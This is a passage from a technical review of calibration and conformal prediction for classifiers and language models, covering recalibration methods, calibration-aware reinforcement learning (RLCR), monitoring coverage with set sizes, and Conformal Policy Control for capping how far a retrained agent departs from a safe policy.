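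The benefit of temperature scaling shrank when the researchers corrupted the images with noise, blur or fog. For a model called EVA, it worsened calibration at the two highest of five severity levels, raising ECE by 0.018 at level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5. It also worsened ConvNeXt's calibration on a collection of unusually difficult photographs.

Both models were underconfident on ordinary images, so recalibration raised their confidence. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time but its confidence is only 70%, and recalibration raises this to 80%. On badly blurred images, its accuracy falls to 60%. Its confidence might then be 62% without recalibration, which is nearly right, but 72% with it, which is far too high. Recalibration removed the underconfidence that had happened to offset the effect of the blur. Two older models in the study, ResNet and ViT, still benefited from recalibration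 on new photographs, so the harm depends on the model as well as on how much the images change.

### What set sizes reveal

An operator can monitor the sizes of prediction sets to bound coverage without knowing the correct labels. An empty set cannot contain the correct label, so coverage cannot exceed the share of non-empty sets, which cannot exceed the average set size. When the sensors changed in Han and colleagues' test, the average set contained 0.72 labels, so coverage was at most 72%. An operator could have concluded from this that coverage had missed the 90% target, although actual coverage was even lower, at 50%. A set that contains every possible label always includes the correct one, so coverage is at least the share of such sets.

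Correia and Louizos use the same reasoning to bound, without labels, the average loss of coverage across all target levels. For each new input, they score every candidate label, and the correct label's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. They acknowledge that such bounds can be loose. For most systems, a wide range of coverage is possible for given set sizes.

A sudden change in set sizes is still a useful warning that the inputs or the model have changed. In Hu and Su's experiment, the share of sets with a single answer fell from 44.6% to 9.2% when they applied pressure to every question. An operator tracking this share would have noticed, although Hu and Su describe the loss of coverage as silent. If only one question in ten were under pressure, a similar drop among those questions would lower the overall share by about 3.5 percentage points, which could easily pass for ordinary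 variation. Larger sets also don't prove that coverage has fallen, because a system should return larger sets for harder questions.

When a model shifts its confidence from the right answer to a wrong one, each prediction set still contains one answer, but coverage can fall to zero. Set sizes therefore can't be used to detect the failure. Detecting it requires labels for a random sample of live cases, including any messages or documents the model received with them.

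An operator can detect a large drop in coverage with few labels. Suppose the operator checks 50 random cases and raises an alarm at ten or more misses. If coverage is still 90%, the chance of a false alarm is about 2.5%. If coverage has fallen to 74%, as it did under the fabricated peers, the chance of an alarm is about 87%. But when the attacker targets one question in ten and overall coverage falls only to 86%, the operator needs about 600 labels for the same chance of detecting the drop.

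## Training a model to state its confidence, compared with correcting it afterwards

A prediction set limits errors, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular answer is right. An engineer who needs that probability can recalibrate the confidence scores without changing the model, or retrain the model to produce more accurate ones. Recalibration is much less work, so it makes sense to try it first.

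### Correcting a fixed model

Recalibration methods start from held-out answers marked right or wrong. Temperature scaling fits a single divisor for the model's raw outputs. A divisor above 1 lowers all confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The order of the labels stays the same, so the model's top answer never changes. Platt scaling is similar but fits an S-shaped curve defined by two numbers.

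*Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases. Suppose three groups of answers, equal in size, have confidences of 60%, 70% and 80%, and accuracies of 50%, 64% and 60%. Accuracy falls between the second group and the third, so the method merges them and gives both a corrected confidence of 62%.

*Histogram binning* sorts the held-out answers by confidence and divides them into bins of equal size. If 140 of the 200 answers in a bin are right, every new answer whose confidence falls in that bin gets a corrected confidence of 70%.

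For a yes-or-no question, temperature scaling and Platt scaling are *one-to-one*, meaning different scores always get different corrected values. Anyone who knows the fitted curve can undo the correction, so it neither adds nor loses information. Binning and isotonic regression can give many different scores the same value, which makes the original scores impossible to recover.

The *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), captures this difference. It is the sum of two parts. The calibration part measures how far confidence is from the actual frequency. The other part, called *refinement error*, is lower when the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to half of its answers, of which 80% are right, and 60% confidence to the other half, of which 40% are right:

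| Correction | Corrected confidence | ECE | Refinement error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.200 | 0.225 |
| One-to-one | 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| One bin for everything | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

Both corrections bring the expected calibration error (ECE) to zero, but the single-bin correction makes the Brier score worse than it was before correction. With a single bin, users can no longer tell the better half of the answers from the worse half.

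### Why a guarantee needs bins

One-to-one corrections keep all the information in the scores, but they can't guarantee calibration for every possible source of data. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) prove this limit for yes-or-no questions in *Distribution-free binary classification*.

In rough outline, the proof starts with a model that gives every input a slightly different score, so no exact score comes up twice. In one possible world, every outcome is a fair coin flip, and the right probability is 50% at every score. In another, the outcome at each score is fixed in advance, but the yeses and noes are mixed so irregularly that they look like coin flips. No finite calibration set is enough to tell the two worlds apart. A one-to-one correction keeps every score separate, so its value at each score should be 50% in the first world and either 0% or 100% in the second, and no single value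 is close to both.

Gupta and colleagues show that if a one-to-one correction is guaranteed to be within ε of the true frequency with probability 1 − α for every source of data, then ε must be at least (0.5 − α)/2. With α = 0.1, the minimum is 20 percentage points, however many calibration examples are used.

Binning avoids the problem because many predictions fall in the same bin. In both worlds, about half of the outcomes in a large bin are yeses, so 50% is the right value for the bin. Isotonic regression also merges scores, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

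The guarantee for binning takes a fair number of labels. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, apply Hoeffding's inequality to each bin and divide α between the bins. With n independent calibration examples and B bins, the corrected confidence in every bin is within

√( log(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

of the true frequency, with probability at least 1 − α. Here ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down, and the formula subtracts 1 because the examples that mark the edges of the bins don't count towards the averages. With α = 0.1, it gives these margins:

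| Calibration examples | Bins | Margin in every bin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10.8 |
| 2,900 | 10 | 9.6 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 20,000 | 22 | 5.8 |

A margin of one percentage point with ten bins would require about 265,000 examples. A weaker guarantee, that a new answer's confidence is within 10 points with 90% probability on average over the bins, requires about 1,500 examples instead of 2,900. Gupta and Ramdas found that 500 were enough in practice on a dataset of credit-card defaults.

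*Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (Viti and Holler, 2026) extends the guarantee to models that label every pixel of an image. One image contains thousands of pixels, but neighbouring pixels tend to have the same label, so they carry less information than independent examples would. The bound therefore includes a measure of how strongly each pixel's label influences the others. Viti and Holler report useful guarantees from as few as 50 images.

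### Which corrections work best in practice

The largest comparison so far is evidence against always using bins, even though the theorem might suggest doing so. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) tested dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tables of data and on images. They ranked the methods by how much each improved the Brier score, because a ranking by ECE would favour methods that merge scores. Their main summary is the *win rate*, the share of rival methods that a method beats in an average experiment.

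For yes-or-no questions, the best methods on average were Platt scaling and two close relatives, which all fit a smooth curve to the logarithms of the model's probabilities. Methods based on bins often scored well on ECE but made the Brier score worse. Isotonic regression also did better when its steps were replaced with sloping lines.

How much recalibration helped depended on the model. It hardly mattered for older kinds of model answering yes-or-no questions about tabular data, where the best win rate was about 0.6 and the uncorrected model's was about 0.5. On images with several classes, the best method had a win rate of nearly 0.95, while the uncorrected models' win rates were below 0.2.

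That best method, *structured matrix scaling*, lets each class's corrected probability depend on the model's outputs for all the classes. With K classes it fits K(K + 1) numbers, and it penalises large values to avoid overfitting. Plain matrix scaling fits as many numbers without a suitable penalty, and it did little better than temperature scaling, which fits only one.

These results are consistent with the theorem, because its proof uses cases where accuracy jumps up and down between neighbouring scores, and real models rarely behave like that. A smooth curve usually gives more accurate probabilities, while bins suit someone who needs a limit that holds without assuming smoothness. An engineer could also fit the curve first and then bin its output using separate labels.

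CalArena did not include language models. Another difficulty is that a language model may not produce a useful score to correct if it reasons before it answers.

### A reward for honest confidence

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. The model generates many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as an answer based on knowledge, and a confident mistake gets the same reward as a hesitant one.

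Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduce *RLCR* (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) to change this. The model reasons, gives an answer, discusses what might be wrong with it, and then states its confidence as a number q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

The first term is the ordinary reward, and the second subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence.

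Suppose the answer has probability p of being right. Then the expected reward is

p × (1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − p) × (−q²) = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so stating the true probability is always best. With honest confidence the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. (The published proof has some sign errors, but its conclusion is correct.)

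For example, suppose the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 100%, it scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of −0.40. If it states 30%, it scores 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, for an average of 0.09.

The choice of penalty can change which answers the model learns to give. Forecasters also use the logarithmic score, which likewise rewards honest probabilities, but its penalty has no upper limit. Under this score, an answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right has a negative expected reward, even if the model states its confidence honestly. The model would do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state a confidence of zero, which carries no penalty.

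Damani and colleagues observed this in a small prediction game where the model was usually unsure. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, so it had perfect calibration and zero accuracy. The model trained with the squared penalty was right 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. On a realistic set of questions, the logarithmic penalty did not cause this collapse, and the results were only slightly worse. Rewarding only calibration, and not right answers, did cause the collapse on those questions.

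### Why the incentive is not a guarantee

The proof shows which behaviour earns the highest reward, but not how close training will come to it. Training adjusts billions of weights in small steps on a limited number of questions, and it can stop well short of that behaviour.

The theorem also does not cover questions that training never included, and the reward does not penalise wrong confidence on them. A model can learn signs of difficulty, such as a missing paragraph, that work for the training questions but may be useless for other kinds of question.

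The guarantee for a conformal threshold applies to the finished system, however well the model was trained, provided that calibration and deployment examples are exchangeable. An engineer who wants a comparable guarantee for an RLCR model's stated confidence has to obtain it separately, for instance by grouping held-out answers by stated confidence and measuring the accuracy of each group.

### How RLCR compares with ordinary training

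In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the training data would include questions the model couldn't answer reliably.

The competing methods all used the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning but obtained confidence in different ways. One asked that model to state its confidence as a number. Another used a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier, trained to predict whether an answer is right. A third used a *probe*, a simple linear formula fitted to the model's internal activations. The last used the average probability of the answer's tokens. None was a conformal method, so the experiment compares ways of producing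 confidence and does not measure coverage.

The table also shows the *ranking score* (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The new tasks are six other question sets on trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: ranking score | New tasks: ECE | New tasks: ranking score |
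|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary training, classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary training, probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary training, token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model from ordinary training nearly always stated a confidence above 90%, and its ranking score was no better than chance. RLCR had the lowest ECE in both settings, but its ECE of 0.21 on new tasks is still large. A model that stated 80% confidence in answers that were right 59% of the time would have the same ECE.

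The experiment did not compare RLCR with recalibrated token probability. Token probability ranked HotpotQA answers better than RLCR did, but had an ECE of 0.36. A strictly increasing correction fitted on a few hundred labels would have kept that ranking and might have removed much of the ECE. So the HotpotQA results show that RLCR beats uncorrected confidence and a trained classifier, but not that it beats ordinary recalibration.

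The new tasks are better evidence for training. On these tasks, RLCR had a ranking score of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the best rival. A strictly increasing correction could not have closed this gap, because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence.

The advantage was smaller on mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR and the separate classifier both had an ECE of 0.10 on similar problems, compared with 0.26 for ordinary training. The classifier ranked answers better than RLCR (0.78 against 0.67). On new tasks, RLCR's ECE was 0.25, slightly below the best classifier's 0.27.

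Damani and colleagues also tested whether the improvement came from the reward or from the written discussion of doubts. Asking the ordinarily trained model to discuss its doubts lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the discussion out of RLCR raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

The benefit varied between models. With OLMo-2, another open model of the same size, RLCR had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.38 for ordinary training. The benefit was smaller with the newer Qwen3-8B, where RLCR had an ECE of 0.23, compared with 0.36.

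Results on a single dataset can mislead. On CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, all the methods were right about 90% of the time, so the ordinarily trained model, which is confident about everything, looked well calibrated. RLCR can also be inconsistent on unfamiliar tasks. When it answers the same question several times, its confidences in incompatible answers can add up to more than 100%.

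### Where the overconfidence comes from

An engineer can read a model's confidence from the probability of the token that states its decision, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe", instead of asking the model for a number. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues examined how training affects this probability in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (January 2026). They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples per task, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, which directly raises the probability of the correct label.

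Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the model already produces. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per question from the models before this training, at least 94.6% of the decision tokens had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right. Training therefore had almost no moderately confident outputs to reward.

To find out why, they replaced the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning from a different question that led to the opposite answer. The decision flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision token again had a probability close to 1. The token evidently repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability depends on how clearly the reasoning points to an answer and very little on whether that answer is true.

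Their remedy adds a term to the training loss that acts only on the decision token. The term pushes the token's probability towards 1 when the answer is right, and pushes all the possible labels towards equal probability when it is wrong.

This target is slightly overconfident. If an answer with two possible labels has an 80% chance of being right, the model does best on the added term by stating a probability of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. At the 88.9% accuracy these models reached on content moderation, this bias alone would produce an ECE of about 0.06, which recalibration could still correct. RLCR's squared penalty does not have this bias.

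### Recalibrating a retrained model

Yaldiz and colleagues tested the combination on content moderation. They trained and recalibrated the models on OpenAI's moderation examples and also tested them on XSTest, a collection of prompts that look dangerous but may be harmless. The table gives the ECE averaged over the three model sizes.

| Method | OpenAI examples | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.193 | 0.189 |
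| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.042 | 0.090 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.113 | 0.153 |
| Reinforcement learning, then isotonic regression | 0.046 | 0.085 |
| Reinforcement learning with the added term | 0.076 | 0.103 |
| Reinforcement learning with the added term, then isotonic regression | 0.033 | 0.049 |

Training with the added term and then recalibrating with isotonic regression gave the lowest ECE in five of the six pairings of model and test set. But recalibration contributed more than the added term. In five of the six pairings, recalibrating the ordinary reinforcement-learning model gave a lower ECE than training with the added term alone.

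Supervised fine-tuning did well without recalibration, but it was less accurate, averaging 86.5% on the OpenAI examples, compared with 88.5% for reinforcement learning and 88.9% for reinforcement learning with the added term. Part of that gap may be because the reinforcement-learning models write out their reasoning before they decide. Yaldiz and colleagues did not recalibrate the supervised models, so it's unclear which combination would have been best overall.

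All of the figures look somewhat better than they would on fresh data, because the researchers chose which version of each model to report by its results on the test set. They also report the recalibration results only as ECE. If nearly every score is close to 1, isotonic regression can produce a low ECE by giving most answers about the same corrected confidence, as in the single-bin example. A Brier score or a ranking score would show whether the corrected confidence can still separate good decisions from bad ones.

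In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) tested more combinations on larger models, up to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They first compared the model's internal activations on ambiguous sentences and on clearer rewrites. The average differences gave a few directions in the activations that are related to ambiguity.

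They used these directions in two ways. *Steering* adds a direction to the activations while the model answers, without changing its weights. *DART* fine-tunes the model while penalising changes to the activations outside these directions. The penalty is strongest on questions where the model already gives the correct answer a high probability, so training is less likely to raise that probability further.

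The original model's calibration error (a smoothed version of ECE) was 0.543 on AmbigQA, a set of questions with several possible readings. Steering reduced it to 0.458, ordinary fine-tuning to 0.127 and DART to 0.090. When Nikas and colleagues replaced the ambiguity directions with random ones, the error was 0.136. Fine-tuning of any kind thus accounted for most of the improvement, and the ambiguity directions for a smaller part. DART's answers matched the reference answers slightly less well than those from ordinary fine-tuning did.

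Nikas and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and a related method to each version of the model. Recalibration alone removed much of the original model's calibration error. Combining it with either kind of fine-tuning often gave a further improvement.

### What happens to prediction sets

More accurate confidence doesn't necessarily make prediction sets smaller. Conformal prediction uses only the order of the nonconformity scores, so a correction that preserves their order also preserves the sets. Temperature scaling preserves the order for a yes-or-no question, so it doesn't change the sets. Platt scaling can change them, because it also adds a constant to the model's score, which can favour one label over the other.

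With more than two labels, even temperature scaling can change the order of the scores. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.50 on each of two images. On the first image, one other label has the remaining 0.50. On the second, 50 other labels have 0.01 each. If the score is one minus the probability of the correct label, both images score 0.50. A temperature of 2 raises small probabilities relative to large ones, so the correct label's probability stays at 0.50 on the first image but falls to 0.12 on the second. The scores are now 0.50 and 0.88, so the threshold and the prediction sets can change too.

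Recalibrating a model's confidence can make its conformal prediction sets worse. Viti and Holler cite 2025 work by Xi and colleagues, which showed that standard recalibration methods fail to improve conformal prediction and proposed a method designed to make the sets smaller. *Are Foundation Models for Computer Vision Good Conformal Predictors?* (2024) studied large, general-purpose image models and found that recalibration made the sets larger with adaptive scores, such as the running total of label probabilities. It also found that models that handle both images and text gave better sets after being adapted to a task with a few labelled examples.

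Both findings make sense, because adaptation can teach a model to tell labels apart, while temperature scaling only reshapes the probabilities it already gives. Fine-tuning similarly made the robot planners' lists much shorter. Binning can also enlarge the sets, because it gives many labels identical scores and the threshold must include either all the labels that share a score or none of them.

In every case coverage still meets its target, provided that the engineer fits the recalibration and the conformal threshold on separate examples.

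### Labels, access, computation and accuracy

| Method | Labels used | Access needed | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature or Platt scaling | Enough to fit one or two numbers | The model's scores | Almost none |
| Histogram binning with ten bins | About 2,900 for a 10-point guarantee | The model's scores | Almost none |
| Separate classifier | Answers marked right or wrong | The question and the answer | A second model reads the answer |
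| Supervised fine-tuning (Yaldiz and colleagues) | 500 | The weights | None |
| RLCR | 15,000 to 20,000 | The weights | A longer answer |

The choice often depends on how much access a company has to the model. A company that uses a model through an online service usually can't train it with its own reinforcement learning, and some services don't provide token probabilities either. The company can still ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree, then recalibrate the resulting confidence score.

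RLCR training generated 32 responses to every question, but a program can label them by checking a numerical answer or comparing a short one with a reference, so nobody has to read each response. Automatic checking wouldn't work for a medical report, which an expert has to judge. A team with only a few hundred expert labels will probably get more from recalibration than from reinforcement learning.

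The methods also differ in how much computation they need to produce an answer. On HotpotQA, RLCR answers averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 after ordinary training. Without the discussion of doubts, RLCR answers averaged 113 tokens, but ECE was higher, at 0.09. With the classifier, the original answers stay short, but a second 7-billion-parameter model has to process them.

Temperature scaling can't change a model's answers, so it doesn't affect accuracy, whereas retraining can raise or lower it. RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary training, and on the new tasks it was 56.2%, compared with 53.9%. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question from the RLCR model and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, which gave the right result more often than a simple majority vote.

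In one variant, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 worked examples of how to discuss uncertainty before training it on mathematics. This gave the best calibration of all, with an ECE of 0.18 on new tasks, but accuracy on those tasks fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary training. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the space for the final answer. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to put arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%.

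Measuring calibration alone would have missed this fault, because a model can be well calibrated even if its answers have become worse. Anyone who retrains a model to improve its calibration therefore also needs to retest its accuracy, including on tasks outside the training data.

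## Limiting how far a retrained model may depart from a safe one

Once a model is retrained, the guarantee on its old threshold no longer holds. For an image classifier, the engineer can easily compute a new threshold on held-out labelled images. This is harder for an agent that makes payments or orders laboratory tests, because the engineer can learn how much harm the new model causes only by letting it act, which may itself cause harm.

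*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) avoids this by using the records of an older, trusted model. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation. The method starts with a safe policy, whose rate of harm is acceptable, and an optimised policy, which was trained to perform better but is untested. It then limits how much more often the agent may take any action than the safe policy would.

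### Combining the two policies

Suppose an agent handles refund requests for a shop. It can ask for proof of purchase, offer store credit or refund the money at once. To keep the example simple, each policy uses the same probabilities for every request:

| Action | Safe policy | Optimised policy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for proof | 60% | 10% | 0.17 |
| Offer credit | 35% | 40% | 1.14 |
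| Refund at once | 5% | 50% | 10 |

The likelihood ratio is the optimised policy's probability divided by the safe policy's. The method caps this ratio at a number β:

combined probability = min(optimised probability, β × safe probability) / total

The total is the sum of these minimums over all actions, so that the combined probabilities add up to 1.

With β = 2, the minimums are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.10. The last is 0.10 because twice the safe policy's 5% is less than the optimised policy's 50%. Dividing each minimum by their sum, 0.60, means the agent asks for proof 16.7% of the time, offers credit 66.7% of the time and refunds at once 16.7% of the time. The agent follows the optimised policy at β = 10, where the cap has no effect, and the safe policy at β = 1/6, where the cap applies to every action.

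A language model can write too many different texts for anyone to compute the total, but the agent doesn't need the total if it uses *rejection sampling*. It draws an action from the optimised policy and accepts it with probability β × safe probability / optimised probability, or always if this number exceeds 1. If it rejects the action, it draws again. With β = 2, it accepts an immediate refund 20% of the time and the other two actions every time.

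### Setting the cap from old records

The calibration set consists of actions that the safe policy took, with their outcomes. Suppose the shop has 1,000 such actions. None of the 600 requests for proof did harm, but 7 of the 350 credits and 10 of the 50 immediate refunds went to fraudsters. The safe policy's rate of harm is therefore 1.7%, below the 5% that the shop will tolerate.

To estimate the harm under a combined policy, the engineer weights each action taken under the old policy by its probability under the combined policy divided by its probability under the old one. Tibshirani and colleagues use the same kind of weight when outside causes change the inputs, but the engineer usually has to estimate it in that case. Here the engineer can calculate it, because the only change is from one known policy to another.

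With β = 2, each refund has a weight of 0.167/0.05 = 3.33 and each credit a weight of 0.667/0.35 = 1.90. The harmful actions have a combined weight of 10 × 3.33 + 7 × 1.90 = 46.7. As a precaution, the method also counts the next action as harmful and gives it the largest possible weight, 3.33. This brings the harmful weight to 50.0 out of a total of 1,003.3, or 4.98%.

| β | Ask for proof | Offer credit | Refund at once | Estimated harm |
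|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 60.0% | 35.0% | 5.0% | 1.80% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% | 3.59% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 16.7% | 4.98% |
| 4 | 14.3% | 57.1% | 28.6% | 7.39% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% | 11.68% |

The engineer tries increasing values of β, starting with the smallest, and keeps 2, the last value before the estimate exceeds the limit. The agent then issues immediate refunds about three times as often as the safe policy and a third as often as the optimised one.

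Reinforcement learning often penalizes departures from an older policy, but someone has to tune the penalty's strength by trial and error. With this method, the shop states the rate of harm it will accept, and calibration finds the cap, β. If the shop later changes that rate, it can recompute β without retraining.

### Why harm may rise and fall with the cap

Changing β changes how often the agent chooses each action, not how fraudulent any particular refund is. Overall harm need not rise steadily with β. If offering credit were the only harmful action, harm would rise as the share of credits rose from 35% to 70%, then fall as it dropped to 40%. Standard conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2024, covers only losses that move in one direction.

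The upward search replaces that requirement. As in the proof for standard conformal risk control, let β* be the value the engineer would choose if the next action and its true loss were also known. Since the search stops at the first failure, the weighted average loss of all 1,001 actions is within the limit at β* and at every smaller value. Given the 1,001 actions but not their order, the chance that any one of them is the newest is proportional to its weight. So for any fixed β up to β*, the expected harm is at most 5%. The actual calculation assumes the worst about the next action, so the value it chooses never exceeds β*.

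This is not quite enough, because the chosen β is not fixed. It depends on which 1,000 actions the engineer happened to see. Prinster and colleagues therefore add a term for how much the choice moves when one calibration action is replaced by another. If ε is the expected relative change in β, α the limit and B the largest possible loss, then

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

The bound works because a 1% change in β changes the probability of any action by at most 1%. In the refund example, with finer steps in β, one more harmful refund among the 50 would lower the chosen β from 2.01 to 1.80, but most replacements would hardly change it. The average change is around 1%, so the shop's limit is about 6%, not 5%.

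Some correction of this kind is unavoidable in general. For a related method, in which the loss itself depends on the setting, Prinster and colleagues construct three bounded losses for which the search fails. Whichever loss is unseen, the other two lead the search to the setting where the unseen loss is highest, so the expected loss is 1.5 times the limit.

### What the engineer has to know

The proof assumes that the safe policy's true rate of harm is within the limit. The method does not establish this, so calling the policy safe requires separate evidence. The shop's record of 17 harmful actions in 1,000 is good evidence that the rate is within a 5% limit.

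The engineer also has to compute the probability of an action under both policies. For a language model, this means multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. A company can do this with models it runs itself, but not with an online service that doesn't provide token probabilities.

The guarantee also requires requests and their consequences to stay the same. If fraudsters notice that the shop now refunds more readily and send more false claims, the old records will understate the harm. The guarantee is marginal, so it does not show whether a particular refund is safe.

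In later rounds, the calibration data come from several earlier policies, and computing the exact weights requires summing over every possible order of the data. The published implementation instead treats the earlier policies as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from a sample. The theorem assumes exact weights, so the guarantee is only approximate in such cases.

### Actions the old policy almost never took

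Suppose the safe policy refunds at once only one time in 10,000, while the optimised policy does so half the time. A record of 1,000 actions will probably contain no such refund, and so no evidence of how harmful these refunds are. The method stays cautious by counting the next action as harmful. That action's weight alone must stay within 5% of the total, so it can be at most about 53. The agent can therefore refund at once in at most about 0.5% of cases, even if the record contains no harm.

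This protects the shop but discards nearly everything the agent learned about immediate refunds. By the same arithmetic, a stricter limit needs more data. With 1,000 calibration actions and a 1% limit, no action can become more than about ten times as likely as it was under the safe policy. With a 0.1% limit the factor is 1, so the agent can't depart from the safe policy at all.

An agent can still change a great deal over several rounds, because after each round the engineer can add the new outcomes to the calibration data and use the latest capped policy as the next reference. But if the safe policy gives an action a probability of exactly zero, the cap is also zero, and the agent never tries it.

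Sampling also becomes slow when the policies barely overlap, because the agent rejects almost everything the optimised policy proposes. Drawing from the safe policy works better when β is small, and drawing from a mixture of the two can help when β is intermediate. Metropolis–Hastings sampling does not need a single bound covering every action, but its samples follow the combined policy only after enough steps.

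### Tests on medical answers and artificial sequences

The medical test used Cherian and colleagues' collection of GPT-3.5-Turbo answers to evaluate the related method for losses that depend on a setting, and it involved no change of policy. The loss was the share of false claims among those a filter kept, which can rise as the threshold gets stricter. Prinster and colleagues tried limits from 0.5% to 10% on 25 random splits of the data.

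The average share of false claims stayed at or below every limit. The filter also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives did, and often many more. The alternatives were Learn then Test and a version of standard conformal risk control that adjusts each loss, as in Emmenegger and colleagues' method, so that it never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The theorem for the new method requires the loss to change smoothly with the threshold, but the share of false claims jumps whenever a claim drops out, so the evidence here comes more from the measured results than from the proof.

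The biomolecular test did cap a changing policy, though it used artificial puzzles called Ehrlich functions instead of real molecules. These puzzles imitate the design of proteins such as antibodies. A language model with 14 million parameters proposes sequences of 32 symbols, which score higher the better they match four hidden patterns. A sequence that contains a forbidden pair of neighbouring symbols is infeasible, like a protein that cells can't produce.

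The safe policy learned from improvements that a simpler search had found. Prinster and colleagues then retrained the model over 20 rounds to prefer higher-scoring sequences. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. The cap kept that share within the chosen limit. At limits above 60%, the capped model found slightly better sequences than the uncapped one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

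A 60% failure rate may be tolerable when a failure wastes one attempt, but not when it costs a payment. The other tests also used loose limits. In one, the agent chose which examples to label for a prediction model, and the cap kept violations within a 20% limit while the model's error fell. In another, a standard optimisation method exceeded a 40% limit at all three levels of randomness tried. With the cap, it stayed well below the limit and found solutions that were about as good or better. None of these tests shows how the method performs when the limit is one in a thousand.

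### Recalibrating after an update

A team that can test its new model safely doesn't need to limit how far it departs from the old one, because it can recalibrate. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which describes a method for limiting false alarms when a classifier blocks actions, lists the steps: freeze the updated model, collect a fresh calibration set, score it, recompute the ranks, and only then deploy.

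How much labelling this takes depends on what the labels describe. The correct diagnosis for an X-ray doesn't depend on the model, so a team can test the retrained model on old labelled images if it didn't use them to retrain the model or to choose between versions. Labels on the claims in a generated biography can't be reused this way, because a new model will write a different biography. Convenient labels can also mislead a team. *ConformalGuard* warns that events confirmed as legitimate are not a random sample, since some were labelled legitimate only because the system cleared them automatically.

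Smaller changes than retraining can also break the guarantee. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied only the temperature and *quantization* of eight small language models. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. With a 90% target on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, coverage was 90.2% when calibration and deployment used the same settings. When the settings differed, coverage averaged 63.9%, and it was 50.8% with the least suitable calibration settings.

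Low temperatures in deployment caused the worst failures. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the second is correct, and the threshold keeps every option above 25%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 66%, 24% and 11%, so the threshold now excludes the correct option. The effects of the same mismatch varied widely across models and datasets, and sometimes it raised coverage above the target, so an engineer can't apply a standard correction.

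If an operator may switch between several settings, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating each one separately and always using the largest threshold. Coverage then meets its target under every calibrated setting, but the prediction sets are larger. This does not help with a setting or a new version of the model that was left out of the calibration.

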